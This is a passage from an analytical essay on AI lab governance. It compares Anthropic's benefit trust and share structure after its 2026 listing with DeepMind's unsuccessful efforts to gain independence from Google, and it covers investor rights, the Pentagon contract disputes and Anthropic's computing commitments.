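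Stein-Perlman was partly right. Other people can overrule the trust, and after the listing they include the managers whose decisions it may need to stop. But he was worried about stockholders in general, and ordinary investors now look like a smaller threat. They cannot outvote the founders in a general election, and Amazon and Google have hardly any votes. The trust is therefore better protected against investors who want higher profits than against founders who have convinced themselves and their staff that the trustees are wrong.

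Stein-Perlman also questioned who could enforce the trust agreement. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue its trustees, so someone else needs that right. The lawyers had written that the company could enforce the agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. This protects Anthropic and its investors against trustees who abuse their position, but it doesn't help members of the public who think the trustees are too timid. If Anthropic refused to seat a director whom the trust had elected, the trust could normally go to court as a stockholder. DeepMind's founders had no comparable position once Google owned the company that held their contract.

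Legal rights may still not be enough in a crisis. OpenAI's board had the power to fire Sam Altman and did so on November 17, 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. If Anthropic's trust used its directors to dismiss Dario Amodei, the staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. They could also vote with the founders to overrule the trust, an option OpenAI's employees did not have against their board.

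### What the trust has done so far

The trust's main visible work has been choosing directors. It put Kreps on the board, then Hastings and Narasimhan, and loops infers by elimination that it also chose Liddell. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is its lead independent director. These roles should let the trust's appointees learn about dangerous models early. The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on the risks and social effects of AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). But it is not known to have removed a director or blocked a decision, so its strongest powers remain untested.

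The trust has also been slow to fill board seats. The committee planned in 2021 was supposed to elect its first director in 2023, but Kreps seems to have joined the board only in 2024. The redesign of the trust may explain that delay. It is harder to excuse the vacancy in his seat, which lasted at least five months in 2026. During that time, the trust lacked the board majority that is central to its design, while the company prepared to list its stock and rewrite its charter.

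The trustees have also changed often. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). By August he had become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026). His move exposes a gap in the safeguards. Trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic's stock, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job there still has a reason to avoid a fight with the people who could offer it. The move does not show that Cuéllar himself was a lenient overseer.

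## Why did Anthropic's backers accept what Google refused DeepMind?

Google had less to lose from Anthropic's independence than from DeepMind's, and Anthropic was in a better position to insist on it. In April 2021, Google refused to let DeepMind out of its sole control. Eighteen months later, it signed the first version of an agreement with Anthropic. Google's stock in Anthropic gives it no vote in electing directors. Sundar Pichai ran Google both times, so a change in attitude toward outside oversight probably doesn't explain the difference by itself.

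| | DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the votes when the lab asked? | Google, once DeepMind began asking for board seats | The founders and early investors |
| Did it ask before or after taking the money? | Before the 2014 sale for promises, after it for votes | Before, starting with its first investment round in 2021 |
| Rival funders | Facebook before the sale; later, too few outside investors | Amazon, Google and others |
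| Cost of leaving the backer | Loss of its research and computing power | Low at first, much higher since it signed long computing contracts |
| Importance to the backer's business | One of Google's two main AI labs | A large customer that is also a competitor |

The last row probably mattered most to Google. Pichai had objected to DeepMind's separation because Google's products needed its research. Anthropic's model, Claude, competes with Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova, so if Anthropic's directors refuse Google something, Google can use its own models. Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic and keep a fee when they resell Claude, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They can make money from Anthropic even though they can't tell it what to do.

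Anthropic also asked its backers to give up less than DeepMind asked of Google. DeepMind wanted to become a global interest company, which would have paid no dividends, so Google would have given up its claim on the profits as well as its control. Amazon and Google gave up votes in Anthropic but kept a full share of any profits. They had put in roughly $51 billion by the time of the listing, and Lichtenberg valued their stakes at over $300 billion.

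### What a walkout would have cost

Reid Hoffman's pledge could not solve the DeepMind founders' legal problems. They and their researchers worked for Google, and non-compete clauses restricted them from joining or starting a rival. Google also owned DeepMind's inventions, including those from before the sale. English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in length and scope. English law also normally gives an employer the inventions and code that its staff produce as part of their jobs.

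If fifty researchers had resigned together, they would have started again without their code, patents or computers. Some might have had to wait months before starting, and Google could have asked a court to stop them. Google would have kept everything they had built and whichever colleagues stayed.

Anthropic's founders had already left OpenAI, and the law made this easier for them because California, where OpenAI is based, voids nearly all non-compete clauses. They too had to leave their work behind, including GPT-3, but Anthropic had no parent company. An investor who disliked its terms could refuse to fund it, and Anthropic could then try another.

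### What Amazon and Google agreed to

The early investment terms are public largely because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined both partnerships in 2024. British regulators can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, even if the deal doesn't give it a majority of the votes.

Google lent Anthropic money through notes that could convert into non-voting shares, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Google. It also supplied computing power and distributed Anthropic's models through its cloud service, both non-exclusively. Silicon Republic reported that Google's $2 billion commitment in October 2023 was $500 million upfront and $1.5 billion over time. Paying in installments can give a backer some influence even if its shares carry no votes.

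Both companies also negotiated a right to be consulted on significant business issues and to give Anthropic advice. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on its partnership with Anthropic, Amazon also obtained the right to hear first about any proposal to take control of the lab and to have time to make a counteroffer. This would help Amazon keep a competitor from buying Anthropic, but would not let Amazon force a sale.

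Google's rights were in a private side letter from October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. Outsiders therefore cannot judge a backer's influence from its class of stock alone.

In November 2024 the CMA concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic, as Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation* reported. It had dropped the Amazon case two months earlier without having to decide whether Amazon had influence, because Anthropic's UK sales were under £70 million and the companies' combined market share was too small. The decisions are good evidence that Google lacked control in 2024 but weak evidence about Amazon, and both partnerships have grown enormously since.

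Non-voting stock may even have suited the backers. A large voting stake would have made it harder for Google to persuade the CMA that it had no influence over Anthropic. Amazon could still own more of the company. According to Lichtenberg, its stake would rise from 14.6% to 23.6% if all its remaining notes converted. A cap limits the conversion, and Amazon chose not to waive it for the listing.

### Is it enough to ask early?

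Timing alone cannot explain why Anthropic got votes. It seems best for a lab to settle the question of control before it takes the money, when its leverage is greatest, but DeepMind asked early, while Facebook was also bidding, and still got only promises.

Google bought all of DeepMind, which gave it the right to choose the whole board. Anthropic sold minority stakes to several investors, so none of them had control to give up when the trust received its stock. DeepMind's founders could in principle have asked Google to leave one special share with an outside body, much as Class T stock works at Anthropic, but Google would then have bought a company whose board it might not control. Even with Facebook also interested in buying DeepMind, the founders might not have had enough leverage to get those terms.

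Anthropic's first investors also needed less persuading. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI's dangers, led the 2021 round. He might have wanted outside oversight anyway. The trust was already part of the company when Amazon and Google made their large investments in late 2023.

Anthropic also kept its leverage after it had the money. It introduced the founders' 50.1% vote at its listing in 2026, when Amazon and Google had already invested about $41 billion. Existing investors stood to make very large profits from the listing, and many new ones wanted shares. DeepMind had little leverage after 2014 because Google owned all of it and nobody else could buy in without Google's consent.

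### Two promises about weapons

Google accepted a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology as a condition of the 2014 sale. In 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon drone program, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons. That same year, DeepMind and its founders signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025, Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. Fourteen months later, Google signed the contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose.

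Alexander Turner, a research scientist, resigned over that contract. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes press reports of its wording, under which the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Turner considers the restrictions worthless because "should not" is not binding.

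The contract appears to breach the 2014 condition as reporters described it, because Gemini comes from the lab that absorbed DeepMind and classified Pentagon work is military. But the sale agreement is not public, and Google, as DeepMind's owner, could have changed its terms.

Turner tried to stop the deal through Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, because he thought Google could lose a hundred ordinary engineers without much harm, but not Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in court, but he is not known to have threatened to quit over Google's own contract. Google had already signed when Dean left in August 2026 to start a company. Pichai spent several meetings trying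 to keep him, so Turner had apparently judged Dean's value correctly.

Anthropic refused the same demand. Its terms for national-security customers prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic refused on February 26. The following week, Hegseth designated Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

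The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, though Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

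Accounts of the dispute credit the refusal to Amodei and the company, and no known source attributes any part of it to the trust. The directors may have discussed it and the trustees may have offered advice, but neither would show that the trust decided the outcome. The trustees might not all have urged defiance, either. Richard Fontaine, a trustee, runs a national-security think tank. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) cites his position as evidence that the trust is close to the people it might need to resist, though his job doesn't show what advice he gave, if any.

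Turner recounts that Hegseth at first claimed military contractors had to stop using Claude, which threatened Anthropic's business with its large cloud partners. Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, also sell to the government and had reason to want the dispute settled. There is no public evidence that they asked for a settlement, but if they had, neither could have voted Amodei out for refusing.

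Anthropic could also afford to refuse. The contract was worth $200 million, about 1% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Rijo gives for the first half of 2026. Refusing was still risky, because the blacklisting could have cost Anthropic far more. But the refusal does not show what Anthropic would do if safety required it to give up a large part of its sales.

### Bills, targets and the share price

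Anthropic now has more to lose by upsetting its suppliers. By the time of its listing, it had promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30, 2026, according to Zinner. The company kept about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale of stock alongside it, which more than covers the first year but is only 13% of the total. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, and at that rate the full commitment equals more than thirteen years of revenue.

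The company must therefore keep growing or find more financing. Even if its directors hold back a powerful model because it seems dangerous, it must still pay for computing. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about $16.5 billion a year, more than the total Google once offered DeepMind over a decade.

The backers' contracts also set conditions on funding. Rijo found in the exhibits to Anthropic's filing that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets, which are blacked out, and that Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. If a delayed release made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose funding without Google casting a vote. Zinner points out that having such rights does not prove that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Much of Anthropic's revenue also passes through these companies.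 Cloud marketplaces accounted for 44% of it in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

Public stockholders have weaker tools, since they cannot outvote the founders and can only sell their shares. A falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money by issuing stock, and it would hurt employees whose pay includes shares. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some legal cover to resist this pressure. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, where Musk's offer was so high that an ordinary board could hardly refuse it, whereas a public benefit company can weigh other interests. The law allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to do so in any particular case.

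Competitors may put more pressure on Anthropic than its stockholders do. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too. A trust can protect directors who want to stop, but it has no power over competitors who continue.

### Did the trust make the difference?

Hassabis spent years trying to change DeepMind's legal structure and has since concluded that "Safety isn't about governance structures." On this view, safety depends on who makes the decisions and whether they have any influence at critical moments. The Pentagon dispute seems to support this view, since it was Anthropic's chief executive who refused and the trust had no known role.

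OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is even better evidence for his argument. A non-profit board controlled the company, and investors could not vote its members out. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The board gave way because it might otherwise have been left with almost no staff.

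Relying on good people is risky because somebody else may be able to remove or ignore them. Hassabis ran Google's AI lab when Google signed the Pentagon contract, and four months later he no longer ran it. When Amodei refused the Pentagon, he knew that Amazon and Google had no votes to replace him. Anthropic's structure helps explain why he could refuse and keep his job, though his decision to refuse may have come from his character.

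A more cynical explanation is that investors accepted the trust because they wanted a growing company's profits and its cloud business, and cared little that the trust might one day elect cautious directors. This explanation fits the evidence from 2023 well, and if it is right, Anthropic may have needed hardly any leverage. But the terms may matter more to investors now. Amazon and Google have over $300 billion in a company whose directors they cannot elect, and they would need other people's consent to change that.

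Other observers credit the founders' votes. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely through their Class F share, and that share is clearly a stronger barrier against ordinary stockholders than the trust is. But it did not exist until the listing, so it cannot explain why the backers agreed in the first place. Before then, the main restraint on Amazon and Google was their own non-voting stock. The founders' votes also do nothing to restrain the founders. Only the trust might do that, unless the founders and employees overrule it.
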